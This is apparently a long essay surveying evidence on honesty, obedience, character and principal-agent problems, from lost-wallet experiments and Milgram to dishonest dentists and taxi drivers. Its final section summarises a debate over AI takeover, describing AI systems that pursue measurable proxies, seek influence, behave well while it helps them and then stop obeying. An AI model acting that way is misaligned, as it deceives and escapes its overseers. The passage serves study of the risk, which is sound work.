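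The public and leading economists didn't expect this result either. Members of the public predicted that 73% of Americans would report a wallet with no money and only 55% would report the one with the most. Economists' predictions were more accurate, but they still expected reporting to fall slightly as the amount of money increased.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the result. Money made about the same difference whether or not there were security cameras or other people nearby, and whatever the local law on lost property. Employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the cash, since more than 98% of the money was returned in the wallets that the researchers collected. Part of the motive was concern for the owner, because people were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet containing money if it also contained a key, which is useless to anyone else. In surveys,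 people also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it, which suggests that guilt can grow faster than temptation as the sum increases.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which leaders set their own pay, where a bigger prize made selfish choices more common. But those leaders chose from options the researchers gave them, and nobody could call their choices stealing. Power often includes a say in what counts as stealing, so a ruler deciding how much to take may be more like those leaders than like a hotel receptionist holding someone else's wallet.

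The receptionist also had some reason to fear being caught if she kept the wallet. A stranger had seen her accept it and could have come back to ask about it, and her employer may have had rules about lost property. Differences between countries are even harder to interpret. Employees in China reported 7% of the wallets without money, the lowest rate of any country in the study. But ordinary people in China seldom use email, as Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) point out. In their own randomized experiments in Shanghai and Beijing, they left wallets with a code for contacting the owner on the messaging app WeChat, and people reported 59%. The two studies differed in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to email alone, but it would be rash to treat the 7% as a measure of honesty.

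### Fear and legitimacy

Most obedience is to laws and bosses rather than to the rules of a dice game, and there are two main explanations for it. One is *deterrence*, in which people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a train ticket costs $3 and the fine for travelling without one is $60. If inspectors check one passenger in ten, the expected fine is $6 per trip, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If they check one in fifty, the expected fine falls to $1.20, and it becomes cheaper to travel without a ticket.

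The other account rests on *legitimacy*, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed. A passenger who believes this about the railway will buy a ticket for an empty train at midnight, even if she thinks the fare is too high. Her motive differs from that of a passenger who thinks it wrong to ride without paying, whoever runs the trains.

The reasons for obeying become important when the subordinate gains power. Fear of punishment disappears once nobody can punish them. Belief in the superior's legitimacy can last longer, but it may not survive the discovery that the superior is foolish or unjust. A moral objection to the forbidden act does not depend on the superior.

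The psychologist Tom Tyler compared these motives in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and questioned 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they thought the offences were wrong, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts. People's moral views best predicted whether they said they obeyed the law. Belief in the legitimacy of the police and courts also predicted obedience, and fear of getting caught mattered less. People who felt that the police or courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, even when they had lost their case. Tyler called this fair treatment *procedural justice*.

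Tyler relied on people's own reports of mostly minor offences, and he did not run an experiment. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argue in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that this kind of research has not shown that fair treatment causes obedience. A strict upbringing might make someone both trust the police and keep to the speed limit. Causation could also run the other way, since people who break the law have more unpleasant encounters with the police and may come to resent them. Interviewing the same people twice helps address reverse causation, but does less to rule out a shared cause such as upbringing.

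Experiments have given mixed results. In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013), Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues gave a script to officers at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, chosen at random. The script made the encounter more courteous and explained its purpose. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police, although only about one driver in eight returned the questionnaire. MacQueen and Bradford tried something similar in Scotland, in *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy During Road Traffic Encounters* (2015), and drivers ended up less satisfied.

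*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most ambitious trial, which measured crime as well as opinions in 120 high-crime places in three American cities. In half of these places, the officers had received a week's training in fair treatment. They made over 60% fewer arrests than officers in the other half, and the places they policed had 14% less crime. Residents there were less likely to say that the police harassed people, but not significantly more likely to regard the police as legitimate. Fair treatment may well reduce crime, but this trial gives little reason to think it does so by making people feel obliged to obey.

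### Danish taxpayers

Denmark has high taxes and little evasion. One possible explanation is that Danes trust their government. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this explanation with the help of the Danish tax authority, which audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half.

Employers, banks and pension funds reported about 95% of Danish income directly to the tax authority. Evasion was well under 1% for this income and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The overall evasion rate of about 2% is therefore weak evidence that Danes are honest, because they had no real opportunity to cheat on most of their income.

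People with income that only they can report are not a random sample of Danes, and some may have become self-employed partly because it makes cheating easier. But the researchers also sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, warning of either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. The letters made people declare more of the income that only they could report and had no effect on the rest, which is good evidence of deterrence. Legitimacy and conscience may also have mattered, since people declared more than half of the income that nobody else reported, though they knew that an audit was possible.

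### Brazilian mayors in their last term

Unlike the Danish letters, which added a threat to people who had been fairly safe, Brazil's term limit for mayors removes a threat from people who already hold power. Mayors can serve two terms in a row, so only those in their first term have to think about re-election. From 2003, the federal government picked towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine their use of federal money. In Itapetinga, in the state of Bahia, the auditors found that the town had advertised contracts for school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and that the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

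Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. In the working-paper version, which used audits of 496 towns, second-term mayors misused an average of about 7.4% of the audited money, and first-term mayors about 5.4%. One would expect this gap if some corrupt mayors hold back during their first term because a second one is worth more to them than what they could steal now.

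Being unable to run again raised misuse by more than a third, but many first-term mayors also stole, and most of the money showed no sign of corruption even in second terms. In towns where local media or a public prosecutor could also watch the mayor, misuse differed little between first-term and second-term mayors.

Second-term mayors may also be better politicians than first-term ones, since they have won twice, and they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan tried to account for these differences by comparing towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won with towns where he narrowly lost, and by comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won again. They concluded that neither skill nor experience explained their result.

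Ferraz and Finan's finding has held up only in part. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used GPT-4 to extract evidence of corruption from 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. About 77% of the reports contained some corruption, and first-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any in theirs. But first-term mayors did not differ significantly in the number of cases or in the share of money involved, which was Ferraz and Finan's main measure. Comparing close elections gave small effects in the expected direction, which could have been due to chance.

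The averages combine periods with very different results. In the audits of 2003 and 2004, which Ferraz and Finan had studied, first-term mayors were less corrupt than second-term mayors. The difference was close to zero between 2005 and 2012, then large again from 2013 to 2015. GPT-4's reading of the reports agreed only moderately with that of human researchers, who did not agree very closely with each other either. But two datasets that did not rely on GPT-4 also show the effect disappearing after 2004, so GPT-4's mistakes are unlikely to explain the disappearance.

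Dahis and colleagues think the courts are probably part of the explanation. Mayors who won in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those who won in 2000, and the risk fell again for those who won in 2012. Prosecutors can bring a case against a mayor in either term, so when they are active, a mayor who no longer needs votes still has a reason to behave. This fits Ferraz and Finan's finding about towns with a public prosecutor. But the comparison covers only four terms, and other things changed during them. For example, the Workers' Party grew quickly in these years, and there is some evidence that its new mayors were more corrupt than other first-term mayors, which would also have narrowed the gap.

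## Whether good character predicts conduct in new situations

Saying that someone has good character usually implies that they will behave well in new situations as well as familiar ones. It suggests that a person who hands in a lost wallet will also fill in a tax form honestly, and could perhaps safely command an army. Psychologists have tested for about a century how well conduct in one situation predicts conduct in another. Some studies found such a weak connection that a number of psychologists, and later philosophers, adopted *situationism*, the view that situations explain conduct better than broad character traits do.

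### Schoolchildren, seminarians and electric shocks

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Time's *Cheater Children* describes tests May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. About 3% cheated even while teachers watched them closely, and more did when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

Children who copied from an answer key once tended to do it again on a similar test. But one kind of dishonesty did not predict another well, and the average correlation was about 0.23. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, that correlation means about 62% of those who were honest on the first will be honest on the second, compared with 38% of those who cheated. Roger Burton re-analysed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency towards honesty, though the correlations between different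 kinds of dishonesty were still low.

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested the helpfulness of 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to record a short talk, either on careers for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and a despised outsider stops to help. An assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

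Among the students with time to spare, 63% helped the man, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. On several occasions, a student on his way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

In the experiment, 53% of the students who were going to talk about the parable helped, against 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and people often cite the experiment as proof that thinking about the parable made no difference. But with only 40 people, a real difference of that size would fail to reach significance about two times in three. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected to the no-effect conclusion in 1975. The effect of hurry was significant, but it also depends on very few people. Five of eight unhurried students helped, compared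 with one of ten late ones.

Almost all the late students later remembered the man as possibly needing help, but some had not realised this as they passed him. Others arrived upset, apparently torn between helping him and reaching the assistant who was waiting for them. This suggests that power could also make conduct worse by making people busier. A new minister with ten times as many decisions to make might overlook people she would once have helped, even though her values are the same and she has no less reason to fear punishment.

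In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the version philosophers discuss most. By 270 volts, the actor was screaming and demanding to be let out, yet 80% of the volunteers went at least that far, and 65% went all the way to 450 volts.

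The 65% figure comes from one version of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate and insistent the experimenter was, how close the victim was, and whether other people in the room refused. Far fewer volunteers obeyed to the end when the experimenter left and gave orders by telephone, so less supervision improved conduct in this case, because the supervisor was the one ordering the harm.

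Ethics committees now seldom allow the full procedure. In 2009, Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, where the actor first asks to be let out, and 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue. Alan Elms, who had worked on the original experiments, complained in *Obedience Lite* that Burger had removed much of the stress that made Milgram's results interesting. In a Polish replication that the British Psychological Society reported, 90% pressed the tenth and last button, even though they had signed a form saying they could stop at any time, according to Quartz's *Researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment*. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2025 experiment that also found obedience close to Milgram's levels. Milgram's result has held up well for the early shocks, but experiments that stop there can't show how many people would go to the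 end.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3%) disobeyed her orders in experiments on obedience, some of which used real shocks. Refusal was much more common with a newer method, described in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. All 53 officer cadets refused at least once to give a shock, and over 60% refused in at least a tenth of the trials. Civilians refused even more often.

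Even people who obey may care about the victim. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a review of this research, notes that many participants tried to help by stressing the correct answers as they read them out. Their concern did not lead them to stop obeying.

### Are broad virtues rare?

From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people lack the traditional virtues. Doris called a trait *stable* if a person shows it whenever the same sort of situation comes up, and *consistent* if they also show it in very different situations that call for it. Someone who never drinks too much at her usual restaurant has a stable habit, but to be temperate in the traditional sense, she must also restrain herself at weddings, at airports and at home alone.

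Harman and Doris accepted that people have stable habits. But they argued that if most people were broadly compassionate, experiments would show them responding to screams and ignoring trifles. Experiments instead show people ignoring screams and responding to trifles, so most people probably lack broad compassion, and Harman and Doris expected the same of other virtues. According to Doris, people instead have *local traits*, such as honesty in examinations. Critics often accuse the two of denying that character traits exist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) points out that Doris has repeatedly said they exist. Both sides now agree that conduct depends on the person and the situation together.

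Some critics dispute the evidence. In one experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up papers, against 4% of those who had not, but other researchers had trouble replicating it. In laboratory emergencies, people often do nothing if a bystander next to them does nothing. But Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened, so the victim usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing.

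Other critics say the volunteers were exercising a different virtue. The late seminarians had promised to be somewhere, and Milgram's volunteers may have thought they owed the experimenter their cooperation. This is plausible for the seminarians who felt torn, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of those who hadn't realised that the man might need help. Nor does it explain why finding a dime made people more likely to help, since no virtue depends on finding one.

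The most popular defence is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties. This may rescue his theory, but it gives no reason to trust an ordinary person with power. Some philosophers add that virtue is a skill people acquire by long practice, but skills tend to be narrow. Experts on baseball trivia, for example, remember baseball facts unusually well but other facts no better than anyone else. If virtue is similarly narrow, practice at treating colleagues fairly may not prepare someone to use a dictator's power fairly, and few people get to practise with that much power.

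### What averages can predict

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to the situationists that they expected too much of single acts. A hundred exam questions are a good measure of how much chemistry a student knows, but one is not. When he had students record their feelings and behaviour each day, one day's record was a poor guide to another's, but averages over many days were much more consistent.

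The *Spearman-Brown formula* shows why. If any two single acts correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* acts correlate at

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If single acts correlate at 0.2, averages over 25 acts correlate at about 0.86. A correlation of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in single acts comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from the particular occasion. Averaging over 25 acts leaves the first part at 0.2 but shrinks the second from 0.8 to 0.032, so lasting differences account for 0.2/0.232, or about 0.86, of the variation in the averages.

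This is a good answer to the claim that low correlations between single acts disprove the existence of character, but it helps less in deciding whether to give someone power. The 0.86 is for predicting the average of 25 more acts, whereas a president who has lost an election makes one decision about whether to leave. The average of 25 past acts correlates with a single new act at only 0.42 (0.2 divided by the square root of 0.232), and even an unlimited number of past acts would not raise this above 0.45.

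The formula also applies only if the new situations are like the old ones. If an act under great power correlated with any one ordinary act at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average of 25 ordinary acts would correlate with it at about 0.10, and the average of a million at about 0.11. Nobody knows the true correlation, and observing more ordinary conduct can't reveal it.

Correlations also only compare people with one another. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out that power makes everyone worse.

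Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book made him a leading figure in situationism, later looked for patterns in inconsistent behaviour. At a summer camp, he and his colleagues recorded how aggressive each child was when other children teased them, when another child approached them, and when an adult warned them. Two children might be equally aggressive on average, even if one fights with other children and obeys adults while the other does the opposite. Mischel described each child by a set of if-then rules. These rules can stay the same while behaviour changes from one situation to the next, including when constraints are lifted.

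William Fleeson asked people to report several times a day how they were behaving. Over a couple of weeks, a typical person was sometimes very talkative and sometimes almost silent, but their average and range changed little from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a whole distribution of behaviour. In most jobs the average matters most, but for someone who controls an army, one act from the far end of the distribution could matter more than all the others. A short record may not include such an act.

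Christian Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that most people lack the virtues, but thinks they have broad *mixed traits*, which combine good and bad tendencies. The people who lied about their die rolls but did not claim the full payment fit this description well. If he is right, character carries over to new situations, and a gain in power could bring out the bad tendencies.

### Consistency tests on language models

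In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied situationism to AI by putting a short, irrelevant story, such as a description of a foul smell, before a moral choice. Even when the choice was easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, less likely to choose the moral option, by an average of 30 percentage points.

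Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any of the models, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story at all, not from its unpleasantness. In a separate test, unpleasant stories made another small model, Gemma 3 4B, 48 points more likely to call everyday actions wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, so these results may not apply to today's best models.

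Two other papers from 2026 also found instability. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models to answer several versions of the same moral question from the viewpoint of a given ethical theory. The answers contradicted each other in up to 78% of comparisons, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may come from the method rather than the models, because the versions differed slightly in emphasis and the researchers had to translate the answers into formal logic.

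In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire. The scores were steady under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a situation such as losing a job. The largest shifts were in AutoGen, software that runs a model as an agent, where conscientiousness fell by almost 20 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. But the models were prompted to take the situation into account, so a model that changed its answers may just have been following instructions.

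Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences of more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are consistent. For example, someone who would rather save a small forest than own a painting should also prefer saving a large forest to owning the painting. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing versions of something from least to most desirable, and had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one. The table shows how often six models passed with and without *reasoning*, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

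| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. The test is harsh because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the choices moved in the right direction overall, and when asked directly which of two versions was better, the models almost always answered correctly.

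The test is too easy in one respect, though, because a model that always prefers the painting, however large the forest, also passes. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from the worst versions to the best. With reasoning on, it passed every comparison about life and species but only 47% of those about religion, so anyone who had tested it only on life and species would have badly overestimated its consistency on religion.

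## Agents who know more than those they serve

Most economists who study delegation assume that agents will do whatever benefits them most, regardless of character. They ask how the principal can make good work in the agent's interest. The answer depends on what the principal can observe, which is often very little when the agent is an expert.

### Where agency rents come from

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two problems. In *hidden action*, or moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after taking the job. In *hidden information*, or adverse selection, the agent knows something beforehand that the principal does not, like a seller who knows that a used car is about to break down. A superior who can't tell a committed subordinate from one whose commitment is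 conditional has a hidden information problem.

Their example of hidden action is a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold and a one-third chance of finding $500. If he idles, the odds are reversed. The owner can see how much gold he finds but not how hard he works. The miner idles on a fixed wage because hard work would earn him nothing extra, so the owner can expect $1,000. If she pays him $100 for a rich find and nothing for a poor one, he has just enough reason to work, and her expected profit rises to about $1,433.

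In the same example, hard work raises the miner's chance of winning the $100 bonus from one-third to two-thirds, which is worth about $33 to him. If $100 is the smallest bonus that gets him to work hard, the effort must cost him about $33. But he wins the bonus two-thirds of the time, so he receives about $67 on average. The other $33 or so is an *agency rent*, the amount an agent gains beyond the least he would accept. An owner who could watch him would pay about $33 for hard work and nothing for idling, so the miner would earn no rent.

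Fines would also eliminate the rent. If the miner received $67 for a rich find and paid $33 for a poor one, a rich find would still be worth $100 more to him than a poor one, but he would earn only $33 on average. But miners without savings cannot pay fines. Nor would it help the owner to hire a rival who offers to work for a $50 bonus, because the rival would idle. The miner earns a rent because the owner can neither see his effort nor punish him much for a bad result.

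### When loyalty pays

A rent gives the agent something to lose. Suppose an agent earns a rent of *r* in every period he keeps his job, and that he gives the next period a weight of *δ* compared with this one. He can gain *G* by betraying the principal, who finds out with probability *p* and dismisses him. Dismissal would cost him

δr + δ²r + δ³r + … = δr/(1 − δ).

He loses this only if the principal finds out, so loyalty pays as long as

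G ≤ pδr/(1 − δ).

| | *p* | *r* | *δ* | Largest gain he will turn down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Betrayal becomes harder to detect | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Outside offers improve | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 |
| He expects to leave soon | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| This is his last period | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the starting point, the agent refuses a bribe of 40. In every other row he accepts it, though he wants the same things as before. The change comes entirely from release of constraint, and the formula doesn't include his years of loyal service.

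Expertise tends to lower *p*, the chance of detection, because only another expert could spot the betrayal. It also attracts outside offers, which lower the rent, *r*. Promotion usually raises *G*, the gain from betrayal. A principal who promotes a capable agent without changing his pay or the audits should therefore expect less loyalty. She can restore it by paying him more. If *p* has fallen to 0.1, she needs to pay a rent of 50 per period to make him turn down a gain of 45, where 10 used to be enough.

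Detection matters only if someone can replace the agent. Otherwise *p* is effectively zero, even when the whole office knows what he did. Soldiers, for example, hold the weapons that someone might need to dismiss them. The formula also covers only one temptation at a time, so it leaves out agents who build a reputation in order to betray it when the prize is large enough.

The model's biggest omission is conscience. If betrayal would cause the agent guilt equivalent to losing *m*, he stays loyal as long as *G* is at most pδr/(1 − δ) + *m*. Brazilian mayors in their last term had no re-election at stake, yet most of the money they handled showed no sign of corruption. Conscience and the threat of prosecution may each explain some of this. One way to separate the two is to change *p* and see how much conduct changes.

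### Formal and real authority

An agent can gain power without anyone's job title changing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, control over what happens. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike from outside, some of them disastrous. Each can investigate which projects are good. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she might choose a disastrous project if she overruled him without knowing which were good.

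A minister might have time to understand only one file in five, while her officials understand them all. She has formal authority over every file but real authority over only a fifth of them. If the number of files doubles, she has real authority over only a tenth, even though nobody has disobeyed her.

A boss could recover control by studying more files, but her officials would then have less reason to look for good ideas. Suppose she understands a share *E* of the files, and an official gets his way only on the rest. If he finds a project worth *b* to himself, his average reward is (1 − E)·b. When *E* rises from 20% to 80%, that reward falls by three-quarters. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a boss may do better with more subordinates than she can properly supervise.

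### Taxi drivers, mechanics and dentists

The natural place to test the theory is the market for *credence goods*, services whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. A patient with a new filling knows that the tooth no longer hurts, but not whether it needed filling. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments, describes three ways to cheat such a customer: doing more than necessary, doing too little, and charging for work never done.

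For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers across Athens by taxi with hidden satellite trackers. Three at a time took the same trip, a minute or two apart. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested to the driver that he did not know the national fare rules either. The 2011 paper covers 174 rides, and the researchers later extended the study to 348.

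In the full study, drivers took detours about twice as long with both kinds of stranger as with apparent locals. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers. An overcharged passenger paid about €3 too much, while the detours cost less than €1 on average. The early version suggested that drivers also cheated richer-looking passengers more, but the full study found no strong evidence of this (Balafoutas 2013, *Don’t get taken for a ride*).

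These drivers kept whatever they overcharged, and with about 14,000 taxis in the city they were unlikely to meet the same passenger again. A driver without a conscience should have cheated nearly every foreigner. What drivers thought a passenger knew clearly affected how they treated him, but most were still honest, and 77% of the English speakers paid the correct fare.

A field study of car repairs by Schneider, which the survey also describes, tested whether the prospect of future business keeps experts honest. He made 91 visits to garages with a car that had prearranged faults, including a loose battery cable and a missing tail-light. On some visits he said he lived nearby and wanted a regular mechanic, while on others he said he was moving away, and the car had packing boxes in the back. Mechanics did completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases and missed at least one of the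 faults in about 80%. The prospect of repeat business did not improve their recommendations or lower their repair prices, but it cut the average diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70.

The loyalty condition can explain both results. A customer sees the diagnosis fee, so a mechanic who wants him back has a reason to keep it low. The customer can't see whether a repair was necessary, so *p* is close to zero, and even the prospect of more future business gives the mechanic almost no reason to avoid unnecessary repairs. However, Schneider could not rule out that these repairs came from incompetence, which the prospect of repeat business would not fix either.

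Kerschbamer and his colleagues avoided that problem by disabling a memory module in otherwise working computers, which produced an unmistakable error message. They took the computers to 61 Austrian repair shops. The average bill was €70 for ordinary customers and €129 for those who said they needed the bill for an insurance company. About a third of the difference came from unnecessary parts and work, and the rest from inflated working time. The shops presumably expected insured customers to check less carefully.

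In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017), one patient visited 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel, which needed no filling according to national guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended invasive treatment, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

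So much disagreement suggests that some of the dentists were poor at diagnosis. But money probably mattered too, because dentists with more free appointments recommended more unnecessary work. Each extra day's wait for an appointment was associated with a drop of more than one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. However, Gottschalk and colleagues did not control how busy each dentist was, and some dentists may have had more free appointments because they were bad at their job.

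### Experts as their own clients

We can also compare how experts serve clients with how they serve themselves. An American estate agent typically keeps about 1.5% of the sale price, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, an NBER summary of Levitt and Syverson (2005). *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, the study itself, covered 98,000 home sales near Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. It found that the agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable ones and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

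On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which the agent would keep about $167. That is hardly worth another week and a half of viewings to the agent, who therefore has a reason to urge the client to accept an early offer. Agents' own homes might also sell for more because they are better kept in ways the data don't record. But the gap was wider where agents had a larger information advantage, and better upkeep would not obviously explain that.

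Evidence on doctors as patients supports the same conclusion. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a 1993 Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or like surgery less, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Experiments in Chinese hospitals are more convincing. When trained test patients described flu-like symptoms, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them. When the patients also showed they knew about antibiotic misuse, the figure fell to 39%. In another experiment, doctors who expected a share of the drug sales wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected the patient to buy the drugs elsewhere didn't prescribe more expensive drugs to insured patients, so a wish to give those patients the best drugs can't explain the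 difference.

Gottschalk and colleagues summarise a study in India of doctors who worked in both public and private clinics. The doctors provided better care in their private clinics on every measure. As with the language models that played boss and king, selection can't explain the difference, because the same doctors worked in both settings.

### What keeps experts honest

Liability has the best experimental support. In an experiment with 936 participants, sellers knew which of two treatments a buyer needed, but buyers did not. A *liability* rule required the seller to provide a treatment that solved the problem. A *verifiability* rule let the buyer see which treatment the seller had provided, as when a mechanic hands over the old parts. In theory, either rule should have made the market work perfectly.

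| Rule | Possible trades that took place | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% |

Verifiability was supposed to lead sellers to set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments, so they would have no reason to prefer one and would provide the right one. But a spiteful seller can then harm the buyer without losing profit. In a follow-up with 128 people, fewer than a quarter acted purely to maximise their own profit. Some were generous, which explains why the market without rules did better than predicted, and others were envious or spiteful. Liability worked regardless of how sellers felt about buyers.

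Liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. A court can't easily establish whether a patient still has a headache, and a car may break down a month after a repair for unrelated reasons. Liability also does little to prevent unnecessary work, because the customer still ends up with a tooth or a car that works.

Licensing can help in principle, because limiting entry raises incomes and gives licence-holders more to lose. But the threat of losing a licence doesn't deter fraud that nobody detects, and Athens taxi drivers hold licences for life. A licence may also show that someone once learned to do the job, but not how hard they try. In the Indian study, private providers without medical qualifications gave care as good as public providers did, because they made more effort.

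Second opinions reduced unnecessary treatment in one laboratory experiment. But on some visits, the Swiss patient told the dentist that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for its diagnosis too. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the dentists did not see a website as much of a threat.

A stronger remedy is to bar the expert who diagnoses a problem from selling the treatment, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) cites American data showing that doctors ordered many more MRI scans after buying their own scanners. Separating the two roles is expensive for surgery or engine repairs, though, because the second expert has to repeat much of the first one's work.

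The evidence on professional norms is mixed. In laboratory experiments, medical students cared more about patients' welfare than other students did, and sellers who had made a non-binding promise cheated less. But medicine may attract kinder people rather than make them kinder. People can also learn bad habits from a trade. In the liability and verifiability game, 96 car mechanics were more likely than students to provide unnecessary treatment, although the difference faded with repetition.

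Competition did not help much either. In the version without liability or verifiability, letting buyers choose among four sellers lowered prices, but the rate of inadequate treatment rose from 53% to 73%. Letting buyers remember how a seller had treated them cut overcharging from 88% to 62%.

### The dispute over AI

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how humanity might gradually lose control of AI. AI systems would pursue whatever people could easily measure, such as profits or few reported complaints, at the expense of what people wanted. Some systems would seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that helped them, and eventually stop obeying.

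The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this was a story about agency failure, which economists had studied at length without finding anything so drastic. He thought that as agents accomplish more, their rents should grow roughly in proportion, leaving principals better off too. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of showing it.

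Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably killed him. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, 36 days into his reign. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and that nobody can count on institutions to punish powerful AIs. But as a commenter noted, a list of deposed children is a selective sample. Showing that the gap in ability matters would require comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult monarchs.

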